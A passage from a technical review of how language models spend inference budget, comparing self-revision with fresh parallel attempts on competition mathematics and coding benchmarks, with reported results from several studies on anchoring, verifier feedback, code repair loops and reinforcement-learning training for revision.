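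When a problem requires a long series of steps that depend on one another, it is therefore better to use one chain, at least until the chain is long enough to finish. After that, the rest of the budget is usually better used for more chains. If a problem has many short routes to an answer, several chains can be better from the start, provided that a checker can recognise a right answer or the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one.

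Exact tracking over dozens of steps is hard for both methods, because short chains can't finish and long ones accumulate errors. Guo and colleagues found that models solved 17% to 42% of one set of such puzzles by reasoning alone, and 76% to 94% when they could hand the exact calculations to a program.

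## Competition mathematics and programming: two studies with opposite results

Once a model has finished an attempt, a developer can use the rest of the budget to revise it or to make fresh attempts. Two studies compared these options on the 2025 AIME and came to opposite conclusions. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) found revision better in nearly every comparison and recommended it as the default. Gu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found fresh attempts better in both mathematics and programming, and ran further experiments to find out why. In most of these tests, the model revised without outside feedback, given only its earlier work and a request to look again.

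### Revision ahead in 43 of 45 comparisons

Sharma and Chopra tested five open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In the parallel condition, a model wrote 3, 6 or 9 separate chains of at most 4,096 tokens each. In the sequential condition, it wrote the same number of chains under the same limit, but each later prompt included the earlier reasoning and a request to look for gaps and errors, which began "Wait, continue your analysis". The request did not indicate whether there were any errors or gaps. In both conditions, a vote among the chains decided the answer.

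Revision scored higher in 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied in one and scored half a point lower in the other. Its largest lead was on the 2025 AIME, where revision with Qwen3-235B and six chains solved 23 problems (76.7%) against 9 (30.0%). The average lead depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Lead of revision on AIME, in points | Lead on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.7 | 3.0 |
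| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.4 | 12.4 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a lead of one or two problems means little by itself. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports an uncertainty of about 3 to 8 points in the AIME scores of small reasoning models. But the two Qwen models gained between 5 and 14 problems in every AIME comparison, which is far too large a gain to be due to chance.

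Sharma and Chopra also propose inverse-entropy voting, which gives more weight to chains that the model wrote with more confidence. Before each token, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 bits if the model is certain of one token and 1 bit if it is evenly split between two. A chain's vote counts for 1 divided by its average entropy. Suppose three chains, each with an average entropy of 0.6 bits, agree on one answer, and two chains, each with 0.3 bits, agree on another. The first answer gets 3 / 0.6 = 5 and the second gets 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7, so the second wins.

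Compared with a majority vote, this method added about 2 points on average in 30 sequential comparisons and 2.6 points in six parallel ones. It helped sequential and parallel solving by similar amounts, so it can't explain the large gap between them.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME with six chains, the main results list 60.0% for revision, but none of the seven voting methods exceeds 50.0% in the detailed results. Using the detailed figures for inverse-entropy voting would turn two of the 43 wins into ties, so the overall pattern would still hold.

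### Fresh attempts ahead

Gu and colleagues tested only reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two Qwen3 models, and two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. Gemini had no set limit on the length of its reasoning, and the open models had a context of about 32,000 tokens. The models attempted the 2025 AIME and 167 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

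For the AIME, the researchers sampled 64 separate solutions to each problem and took majority votes among smaller groups of them. For revision, they ran eight chains of eight solutions each and scored the latest solution. The model saw either all its earlier solutions or only the previous one, in both cases without the full reasoning behind them.

For the same number of solutions, fresh attempts did better than revisions in both subjects. Showing the model only its last solution worked slightly better than showing it all of its earlier ones. On the AIME, "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its answer, which sometimes made the Qwen3 models less accurate as they revised their answers. In programming, Gemini 2.5 Flash could match fresh attempts on medium-difficulty problems by revising its last solution, but it did worse on hard ones.

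### The vote, the longer context and the lack of exploration

Gu and colleagues first tested whether the revisions scored lower because only the fresh attempts had a majority vote. When they applied a vote to the AIME revisions too, the scores became steadier but no higher. They then assumed a perfect verifier, and the gap remained or widened. The revision chains therefore contained correct solutions to fewer problems, so choosing better among their solutions could not have closed the gap.

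The next experiment tested whether longer prompts made the model worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted the programming problems with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each question. A single solution was right 62.2% of the time without the extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it. The best of eight solutions scored 77.8% in both cases. Length alone evidently did little harm, and revision prompts that included only the last solution were just 1,000 to 2,000 tokens longer. But a model can probably ignore unrelated code more easily than its own earlier attempt at the same problem.

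That left the possibility that an earlier solution keeps the model from exploring other approaches. The models wrote much less reasoning when they were given an earlier solution. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier programs, its thinking fell to an average of under 2,000 tokens in the longest chains, even though its thinking tokens had no limit.

In one AIME problem, the task is to count the ordered triples of positive integers up to 3^6 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3^7, and to give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. The correct answer is 735. In its seventh solution, Qwen3-14B wrongly assumed that the sums of cubes are spread evenly over all remainders modulo 3^7, which gives 3^18 / 3^7 = 3^11 = 177,147 triples and the answer 147. In its eighth solution, the model made the same assumption in almost the same words and again answered 147.

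To measure this more widely, Gu and colleagues used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that software can compare for similarity. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's programming solutions, the average similarity was 0.877 between fresh attempts and 0.963 between successive revisions. Revisions were more alike than fresh attempts for every language model, in both subjects and with both embedding models.

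High similarity isn't harmful in itself, since a chain that repeats a right answer also has it. Gu and colleagues found better evidence of harm in a further experiment, where they put a chain of earlier solutions in the prompt and sampled several new ones from it in parallel. The earlier solutions helped when the model wrote only one new solution. When it wrote more, and a correct one was always picked if there was one, the model did better without the earlier solutions in the prompt.

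Gu and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-14B's attention. Language models contain induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what came next. Attention maps showed these heads linking each new solution to matching passages in the old ones, whether those were right or wrong. This fits the idea that the model copies, but the researchers didn't switch the heads off to test whether the copying stopped.

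*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found that models revising their own answers up to five times gained almost nothing after the first revision. In a side experiment on jokes, Sharma and Chopra found that revisions covered a narrower range of topics than fresh attempts did.

### Errors from hidden tests

In the programming experiments with feedback, the model normally received errors only from the public tests, so a chain stopped once a program passed them, even if that program later failed the private ones. In other cases, the model kept failing the same public test without trying anything new. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions.

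Gu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and also showed the model errors from the private tests, so that every wrong program led to a message about what had gone wrong. With this feedback, revision matched fresh attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement came on medium-difficulty problems.

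This is a generous test of feedback, because the message for a wrong output included the input and the expected output. The fresh attempts never received this information, and in real use nobody has a complete set of hidden tests. Both methods could use the private tests to choose among their solutions, so the verifier didn't favour revision. Even with such detailed feedback, revision generally only matched fresh attempts.

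A bare verdict contains much less information. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) used a perfect verifier to decide when a model should correct itself again, and about half of the successive corrections repeated the previous answer. *ReAPO* (2026) reports a better result with very short chains of attempts. It tested a small Qwen model on the 2025 AIME, comparing fresh attempts with pairs in which the second attempt followed a verifier's verdict on the first. Fresh attempts needed 2,048 responses, about 1.7 times as many as the pairs, to solve the same number of problems, but they did slightly better when the response budget was very small. Each chain had at most two attempts, so the model had little opportunity to persist with a wrong approach.

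### Did the token limit decide the first study?

The two studies set very different limits on output length. Qwen recommends an output length of 16,384 tokens for Qwen3-235B and reports a score of 70.3% on the 2025 AIME. Sharma and Chopra allowed a quarter of that length per chain, and their parallel votes with the same model scored between 23.3% and 36.7%. A vote usually does at least as well as an average single attempt, so scores this far below the published one suggest that many chains ran out of tokens before they reached an answer.

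Revisions let a sequential chain continue past the limit, because each prompt contained the unfinished reasoning and asked the model to continue. Six calls could produce a single chain of 24,576 tokens, while every parallel chain had to stop at 4,096. If a problem needed 10,000 tokens, parallel chains could solve it only by luck, however many were run, but a sequential chain could finish on the third call. Sharma and Chopra also dropped invalid answers from the vote, so a chain that stopped before giving an answer didn't count.

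This explanation is an inference, since Sharma and Chopra don't report how many chains reached the limit, but other work makes it plausible. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) allowed eight times as many tokens and still found that up to 11% of AIME attempts were too long. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, at half its token budget, scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 53% with no reasoning.

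The table below compares the published 2025 AIME scores of four of the models with their results in the study. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a score for each of its models at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Published score | Parallel, 4,096 tokens per chain | Revision, 4,096 tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.3% | 23.3–36.7% | 50.0–76.7% |
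| Kimi K2 | 49.5% | 43.3–46.7% | 50.0–63.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.4%, 80.0% or 92.5% | 50.0–56.7% | 53.3–63.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.1%, 72.1% or 91.7% | 40.0–46.7% | 40.0–60.0% |

Of these four models, Qwen3-235B fits the explanation best. On GPQA-Diamond, its parallel votes scored 64.7% to 69.2%, and revision raised the score to about 80%, slightly above the model's published score of 77.5%. Most of the apparent gain there only restored the accuracy the model could already reach with enough tokens.

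The results for the other three models are less clear. Kimi K2's parallel scores on the AIME were close to its published score, yet revision raised them by up to 20 points, or six problems. The GPT-OSS models scored about as well in parallel as they do at low effort, but Sharma and Chopra don't state which effort setting they used. If it was medium, the limit would explain the shortfall, but if it was low, the models may rarely have reached the limit.

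Sharma and Chopra also varied the total budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, using Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond, and revision stayed 6.6 to 8.9 points ahead. The token limit could still have affected the results, because a larger total doesn't necessarily give each parallel chain more tokens.

### What each study held equal

The studies also used different budgets. Sharma and Chopra gave both methods the same number of output tokens, while Gu and colleagues compared them at the same number of solutions. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model can write in one sequential run from the total over all runs.

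| | Sharma and Chopra | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held equal | Output tokens allowed | Number of solutions |
| Room for each attempt | 4,096 tokens | About 32,000 tokens, or no set limit |
| What a revision could see | Earlier reasoning | Earlier solutions without the full reasoning |
| Models | Two reasoning models, three without long thinking | Reasoning models only |
| Better method | Revision | Fresh attempts |

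Each study's design favoured the method that won. One put a tight limit on every call, so a model could think for longer only by revising. The other compared equal numbers of solutions, which let fresh attempts use more tokens in total because the models thought less when they revised. The results are compatible if revision helps mainly by letting a model finish its reasoning, and helps less once every attempt has enough tokens to finish. The graph puzzles in the previous section showed a similar pattern: one long chain did better than voting until the chain was long enough to finish, and voting did better after that.

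Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, came closer to a fair test by allowing 38,912 tokens per response and counting the tokens the model wrote. They used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on the 2026 AIME and a 2026 student competition called HMMT. A chain of revisions overtook a majority vote over ten fresh attempts by its fifth attempt, with 68.6% fewer tokens. At a similar number of tokens, revision was 2.1 points ahead, which is less than one problem on an exam of 30. A high token limit therefore doesn't always favor fresh attempts. The short reasoning that Gu and colleagues describe as laziness also means that revisions use fewer tokens, so a comparison by tokens favors revision more than a comparison by solutions does.

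### A more neutral prompt

Wu and colleagues knew of the earlier findings about repetition and worded their prompt to avoid it. The prompt included the model's last solution in full, described only as "a previous attempt", and an instruction to solve the problem independently. They didn't tell the model that the attempt was wrong or ask it for corrections.

One example starts with a stick that has one red end. Someone picks a piece at random and cuts it in half, and does this five times. The task is to find the average length of the piece with the red end. The first cut always halves the red piece. The second hits it half of the time, so on average it leaves 3/4 of the length, and the next three leave 5/6, 7/8 and 9/10. The answer is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 × 9/10 = 63/256. Of eleven fresh attempts, three gave 1/10 and two gave 63/256, so a majority vote chose the wrong answer. A chain of revisions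 reached 63/256, but only on its eleventh and last attempt.

To compare prompts, Wu and colleagues measured how often a revision fixed a wrong answer and how often it broke a right one. Let f be the first rate, b the second and a the current accuracy. A revision raises accuracy as long as f(1 − a) is greater than ba. If the rates stay constant, accuracy settles where the two are equal, at f / (f + b). The model's first attempts were right 53.8% of the time, and ten revisions changed that as follows:

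| What the prompt contained | Final accuracy | Wrong answers fixed per revision | Right answers broken per revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, neutral wording | 63.6% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Full solution, request to check and correct | 60.4% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Final answer only | 59.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Solution to a different problem | 50.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% |

When the model saw a solution to a different problem instead of its own work, it had to start more or less from scratch. It corrected far more wrong answers, but it also changed far more right answers to wrong ones. Anchoring to its last attempt makes a model miss some solutions, but it also helps the model keep most of the right answers it has found. This helps explain why revision can look poor when a perfect verifier chooses among all the attempts and still do well when only the last answer counts.

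The neutral wording led to more corrections than a direct request, but the model still fixed fewer than 4% of its wrong answers per revision. The evidence for this prompt comes only from mathematics and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Switching models to restore exploration

Rance and colleagues studied the same problem over much longer chains and tried a stronger remedy. They call a group of similar answers an attractor if a chain in the group has less than a 10% chance of leaving it at the next step. To find attractors, they had a model summarise each answer, grouped similar summaries and counted how often chains moved between groups.

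The experiments combined three revision methods, three open models and three sets of mathematics problems and games. On average, 53.8% of the chains entered an attractor within their first four steps. The rate was highest for Recursive Self-Aggregation, which writes each new answer from several old ones, perhaps because having more answers in the pool gives a chain more chances to enter an attractor.

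An attractor is only a problem if the answers in it are wrong. One problem is to find the smallest n such that, in every convex polygon with 1,001 sides, any n diagonals are together at least as long as all the others. One chain found the right answer, 499,000, immediately and kept repeating it. Another made a different mistake in each of its first three answers, then settled on a false argument that the regular polygon was the worst case and stayed with it. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping from wrong attractors could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. They base this estimate on pairs of chains in which only one ended in a wrong attractor.

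The proposed remedy is to pick the model at random for each call, on the theory that one model may not get stuck on the same ideas as another. Mixing GPT-OSS-120B with two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B, reduced the share of chains that entered an attractor early by an average of 21.2 percentage points compared with GPT-OSS-120B alone. Rephrasing the question or making the sampling more random brought no clear improvement.

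The weaker models can help even when their answers are wrong. On one olympiad problem, GPT-OSS-120B kept answering 17,424, which is 132², while Gemma often answered 132. When GPT-OSS-120B had to combine the two, it detected an inconsistency and answered 263. In the next round it reached the correct answer, 263² = 69,169.

Rance and colleagues gave each method 60 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which a method found a correct answer at any point. Recursive Self-Aggregation gained the most from mixing.

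| Problems | Fresh attempts, GPT-OSS-120B | Self-aggregation, GPT-OSS-120B | Self-aggregation, mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench, 400 problems | 82.8% | 80.0% | 87.2% |
| AMO-Bench-P, 39 problems | 64.5% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Reasoning Gym Games, 100 problems | 79.0% | 79.0% | 81.3% |

Across all three revision methods, mixing models scored an average of 3.3 points higher than fresh attempts from the same mixture. Fresh attempts from GPT-OSS-120B alone were stronger, which reduced the lead to about 1.9 points. For the two methods other than self-aggregation, that lead was under one point.

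Better coverage doesn't guarantee a better final answer, because a chain that leaves wrong answers more easily also leaves right ones. Simple mixing ended with lower accuracy than GPT-OSS-120B alone, so Rance and colleagues tried a schedule that begins with GPT-OSS-120B writing about 83% of the answers and gradually phases out the weaker models. This raised the final accuracy of self-aggregation by 2.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench and 2.3 points on the games, at a lower cost. They compared that accuracy only with self-aggregation by a single model, not with a vote among fresh attempts. Switching models therefore closes the gap in the number of problems solved at some point, but we don't yet know whether it does the same for final answers.

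The experiments also didn't include frontier models, and stronger models may have less to gain. When Rance and colleagues mixed GPT-OSS-120B with the newer Qwen 3.5 122B, coverage on IMO-AnswerBench didn't improve, because the models had already solved 389 and 395 of the 400 problems on their own.

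## Failed programs and plans: revising against starting afresh

The output of a failed test contains information about what went wrong, so many coding tools run a repair loop in which the model writes a program, software tests it, and the model revises the program after reading the output. As with other kinds of revision, a fair evaluation compares repair with an equal number of fresh attempts checked by the same tests.

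### Repairs against the same number of fresh programs

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repairing failed programs with writing new ones, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model first writes several programs for a problem. If none passes the tests, the model receives each program with its error message, explains the fault and writes a repaired version. A repair counts as another program, so ten original programs with one repair each are compared with 20 fresh programs.

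Whether repair beat starting afresh depended on how the budget was split between original programs and repairs. On 300 problems from the APPS benchmark, GPT-4's success rate with ten originals and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs. With two originals and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times the rate with 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that having more originals makes it more likely that at least one is close to correct. If there are only two and both use the wrong algorithm, all 20 repairs may fail.

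They suspected that the model's explanation of the fault was the weak point, so they had a stronger model write it. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's errors, GPT-3.5's repairs did better at every budget than its unaided repairs or its fresh attempts. The comparison counted only programs, so GPT-4's explanations did not count towards the budget. A developer with access to GPT-4 could also have asked it to write the program.

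In a smaller experiment, 16 people explained the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs, with two explanations for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time when GPT-4 used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it used the human ones. On competition-level problems, the human explanations raised the rate from 3.7% to 14.7%. The researchers found obvious errors in 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations but in only 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two of the human explanations contained code, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying solutions.

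The human explanations clearly led to better repairs. But the experiment included no fresh attempts at the same problems, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 would have done even better by starting again.

### Taking the critique away

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 instances each of four puzzles. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The other two were Blocksworld, the block-stacking task described earlier, and Mystery Blocksworld, the same task with the names of the objects and actions disguised.

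GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to revise its answer, and each prompt contained all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The feedback came from GPT-4 itself or from a sound verifier, a program that accepts every correct answer and rejects all others. In another condition, GPT-4 received no feedback, and the same verifier checked 15 or 25 fresh attempts.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
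|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Verifier, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Verifier, first error described | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Verifier, 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Verifier, 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Averaged over the four puzzles, GPT-4 solved 16% with one attempt and 42.5% when the verifier described the first error. With 15 fresh attempts it solved 36%, about three quarters of the gain, without any critique or memory of earlier answers. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong worked no better than fresh attempts on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 later gained from a bare verdict on tasks with written grading criteria. With 25 fresh attempts, GPT-4 solved an average of 43%. The prompts for these attempts stayed short, while those in the feedback loop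 grew after every failure.

In Blocksworld, however, describing the first error raised GPT-4's success rate from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% for 25 fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues write that the level of feedback made very little difference, but this is true only of the other three puzzles. Describing the first error didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 could use the description only when the names made sense to it. Listing every error was no better than describing the first one.

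The verifier mattered far more than the critique. On all four puzzles, a majority vote over 15 answers, which uses no verifier, did about as well as a single attempt.

GPT-4 was a poor replacement for the verifier, mainly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, and its critiques of colourings mentioned links that didn't exist. A loop that uses GPT-4 as the checker discards a correct answer when GPT-4 rejects it, and may end with a wrong one. On Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

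### A placebo for feedback

In the study of small programming models that served earlier as an example of a fair control, Verma also separated the effect of the failed program from that of the test output. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model writes this:

```
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

For the list [3, 5, 5], the function returns 5 instead of 3, because it counts the repeated 5 twice. Verma's four conditions would give the model these prompts for its next attempt:

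| Condition | What the prompt adds to the original task |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | Nothing |
| Failure notice | The program and a statement that it is incorrect |
| Test output | The program, the input [3, 5, 5], the expected result 3 and the actual result 5 |
| Reflection | The same as test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure before rewriting |

The failure notice is the control. Comparing its results with those of a fresh attempt measures the effect of showing the model its failed program, and comparing them with the results of giving the test output measures the effect of the information about the error.

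Verma tested Qwen2.5-Coder at three sizes on the MBPP+ benchmark, again with up to eight retries. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total number of tokens the model generated.

| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9%, 63,000 tokens | 77.8%, 76,000 | 82.0%, 49,000 |
| Failure notice | 68.8%, 90,000 | 70.9%, 89,000 | 80.2%, 59,000 |
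| Test output | 68.8%, 129,000 | 73.5%, 84,000 | 81.0%, 55,000 |
| Reflection | 68.8%, 345,000 | 74.3%, 284,000 | 82.8%, 122,000 |

For the smallest model, the placebo and the test output each raised the score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, less than fresh attempts did. The information in the test output therefore had no measurable benefit for this model, and for the other two its advantage over the placebo was too small to be statistically significant. This is a strong negative result because the test output came from the same tests that decided the score, which should have favoured feedback.

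Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, which Gu and colleagues also found in reasoning models. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were near copies of the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. In the example above, a near copy might rename a variable and keep the faulty line. Asking the model to reflect reduced near copies by about a third but didn't help the smallest model solve more tasks.

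Prompt length alone doesn't explain the loss. In another experiment, Verma put two solved examples from other tasks in the prompt before the first attempt. This had no significant effect on the success rate, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 3.5 points.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters but found that the test results did help. It covered 290 task-model pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Fresh attempts solved 26 of them, and retries that showed the model only the failed program solved 8. Adding facts from the failed tests raised this to 26, while adding the same number of generic bullet points raised it to only 11. The facts made up for the harm of showing the failed program but gave no advantage over starting again. The benefit of real facts over generic text is uncertain,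 because it reversed in a small additional sample.

### Better first attempts, smaller losses

Verma tested only short functions and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The loss from showing the failed program shrank as first attempts improved. This pattern held across two model families, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the loss persisted when Verma ran the smallest Qwen model at full numerical precision instead of in compressed form.

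| Model | First attempt | Loss from failure notice against fresh attempts | Loss per 100 tasks failed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9 points | 18 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 6.1 points | 14 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 59.8% | 6.9 points | 17 |
| DeepSeek, 6.7 billion | 60.8% | 4.5 points | 11 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.9% | 1.9 points | 7 |

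Verma reports a correlation of 0.96 between first-attempt success and the size of the loss, and attributes it to the harm from committing to a bad first attempt. Staying close to the first program does little harm if that program is nearly right.

However, part of the trend arises because a model retries only the tasks it failed, so a better model has fewer tasks on which to lose points. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the loss by the share of tasks the model failed at first. The corrected loss is about the same for the four weakest entries and falls only for the two strongest. That still supports Verma's explanation, but two models are little evidence of what would happen with much better ones.

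*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested larger models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It compared a first attempt followed by up to four repairs with five fresh attempts.

| Model | With repairs | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

The smallest model did better with fresh attempts, while two of the larger ones solved more problems with repairs, by margins of six and four. Repairs also used fewer tokens in all four cases. These results fit the idea that stronger models lose less from seeing their failed programs, or even gain from it. But the repair loop always took the model's most probable next token, while the fresh attempts involved random sampling, so the feedback wasn't the only difference. Arimbur also had no placebo condition,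 so it is unclear whether the larger models used the error messages or just revised their programs well.

Repair success varied with the type of error. Across all seven models in the study, about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name were successfully repaired, compared with about 45% of those where the program ran but gave a wrong result. An error message about an undefined name is almost enough to identify the fix, whereas a wrong result can have many causes.

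*InteractBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on harder problems, in which a program must find hidden data by sending a limited number of queries to a judge. Revision mainly fixed failures in running the program, and how well it worked depended on the model. But most failures were of another kind. For GPT-5.2, 61% of failures came from programs that followed the rules for interacting with the judge but gave a wrong answer.

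### Agents that can run their own code

Coding agents choose when to run a program and what to test. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared such an agent with repeated independent calls to the same model on 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces. With OpenAI's o3 and several other models, independent calls solved more problems than the agent, both at the same cost and with the same number of calls. Some agents kept making small changes to an approach that couldn't work.

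The comparison favoured independent calls because the contest's judge checked every program they produced, and one accepted program was enough. An agent run apparently submitted only one program, even after dozens of calls. When the agent's budget was split among three separate runs, it had three chances and still did worse than independent calls, but they had far more chances. Part of their advantage may therefore come from using a perfect verifier more often.

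In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only each agent's access to feedback. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Both agents could read and edit files in every condition, but in one condition they couldn't run the project's code. This restriction lowered the success rate by only 1.25 points on average, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

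Two observations help explain the small difference. In 54% to 66% of cases, the agents finished after a single edit, so there was no revision for feedback to improve. And when agents that could run code failed, 81% to 100% of their programs had passed the agents' own tests before failing the official ones, so the feedback showed no error to fix. Gu and colleagues found the same weakness with public contest tests.

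Poor tests weren't the only problem. In the same experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker open model, only 11% of failed programs passed the agent's own tests. The tests therefore revealed most failures to the model, yet it solved about 10% of the bugs with or without running code.

Lin and colleagues measured how much running code helps within one attempt, but did not compare revising with starting again. SWE-bench also uses public bugs, so the commercial models may have seen some of the fixes in training. The open model's training data predates part of the benchmark, but its success rate was 10%, so its results provide little evidence about strong agents.

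### Training a model to use test results

Most of these models had no special training in revising a program after a failed test. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to do this on competition problems. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward. After each failed program, the model received the public test results and tried again, up to three attempts in total. The reward was 1 if the final program passed all the tests, including the private ones, and −1 if it didn't, with a small penalty for any response without valid code.

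They then compared three attempts with feedback against three fresh attempts on CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems. With either method, only one of the three programs counted.

| Model | Three fresh attempts | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
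| 70 billion, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback made little difference, and the models often repeated the same program even after receiving an error message. After training, feedback added 6.3 points to the smaller model's score and 9.8 to the larger one's. With training on single attempts instead, the larger model's score with feedback rose only to 32.9%, so most of the improvement came from practice at revising.

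Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the content of the test results or had only learned to try something different after each failure. They replaced the real results with those from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs, which shows that they used the content. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly, so greater variety between attempts evidently accounts for part of the gain too.

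Training helped less when the model was allowed more attempts. With 100 attempts and ten programs submitted per problem, training raised the larger model's score from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues think that reinforcement learning made the model's outputs less varied, which matters more when there are many attempts.

Later methods differ mainly in how they reward the attempts before the last one. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, assume that a model can get from any failed program to a correct one in a single revision, which lets them reward each attempt separately. They also train a verifier to score the programs. *MURPHY* (2025) criticises methods that give every attempt in a chain the same reward, because these can't distinguish attempts that led towards the solution from those that led away from it.

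*RefineRL* (2026) reports that 4-billion-parameter models trained to refine their own solutions beat 32-billion-parameter models at competitive programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines specialised training with a loop that generates and corrects programs within the contest's submission limit, and applies both to problems from the 2025 and 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics.

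### When a model can check an answer

Many tasks have no tests, so a model has to judge the answers. People often hope this will work because they think checking is easier than solving. A completed Sudoku is quick to check, for example, but filling one in may take a long search. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that this doesn't hold for language models. In his view, they retrieve approximate answers from their training instead of working them out, so a problem that is easier to check in theory needn't be easier for them to check. He recommends external verifiers that are guaranteed to be correct. He also warns that a person who knows the answer and keeps prompting until the model finds it may be doing the checking without realizing it.

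In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems to measure how much accuracy rises if a solver keeps making fresh attempts until a verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the final accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are right. The improvement, which they call verifier gain, is that share minus the solver's own accuracy.

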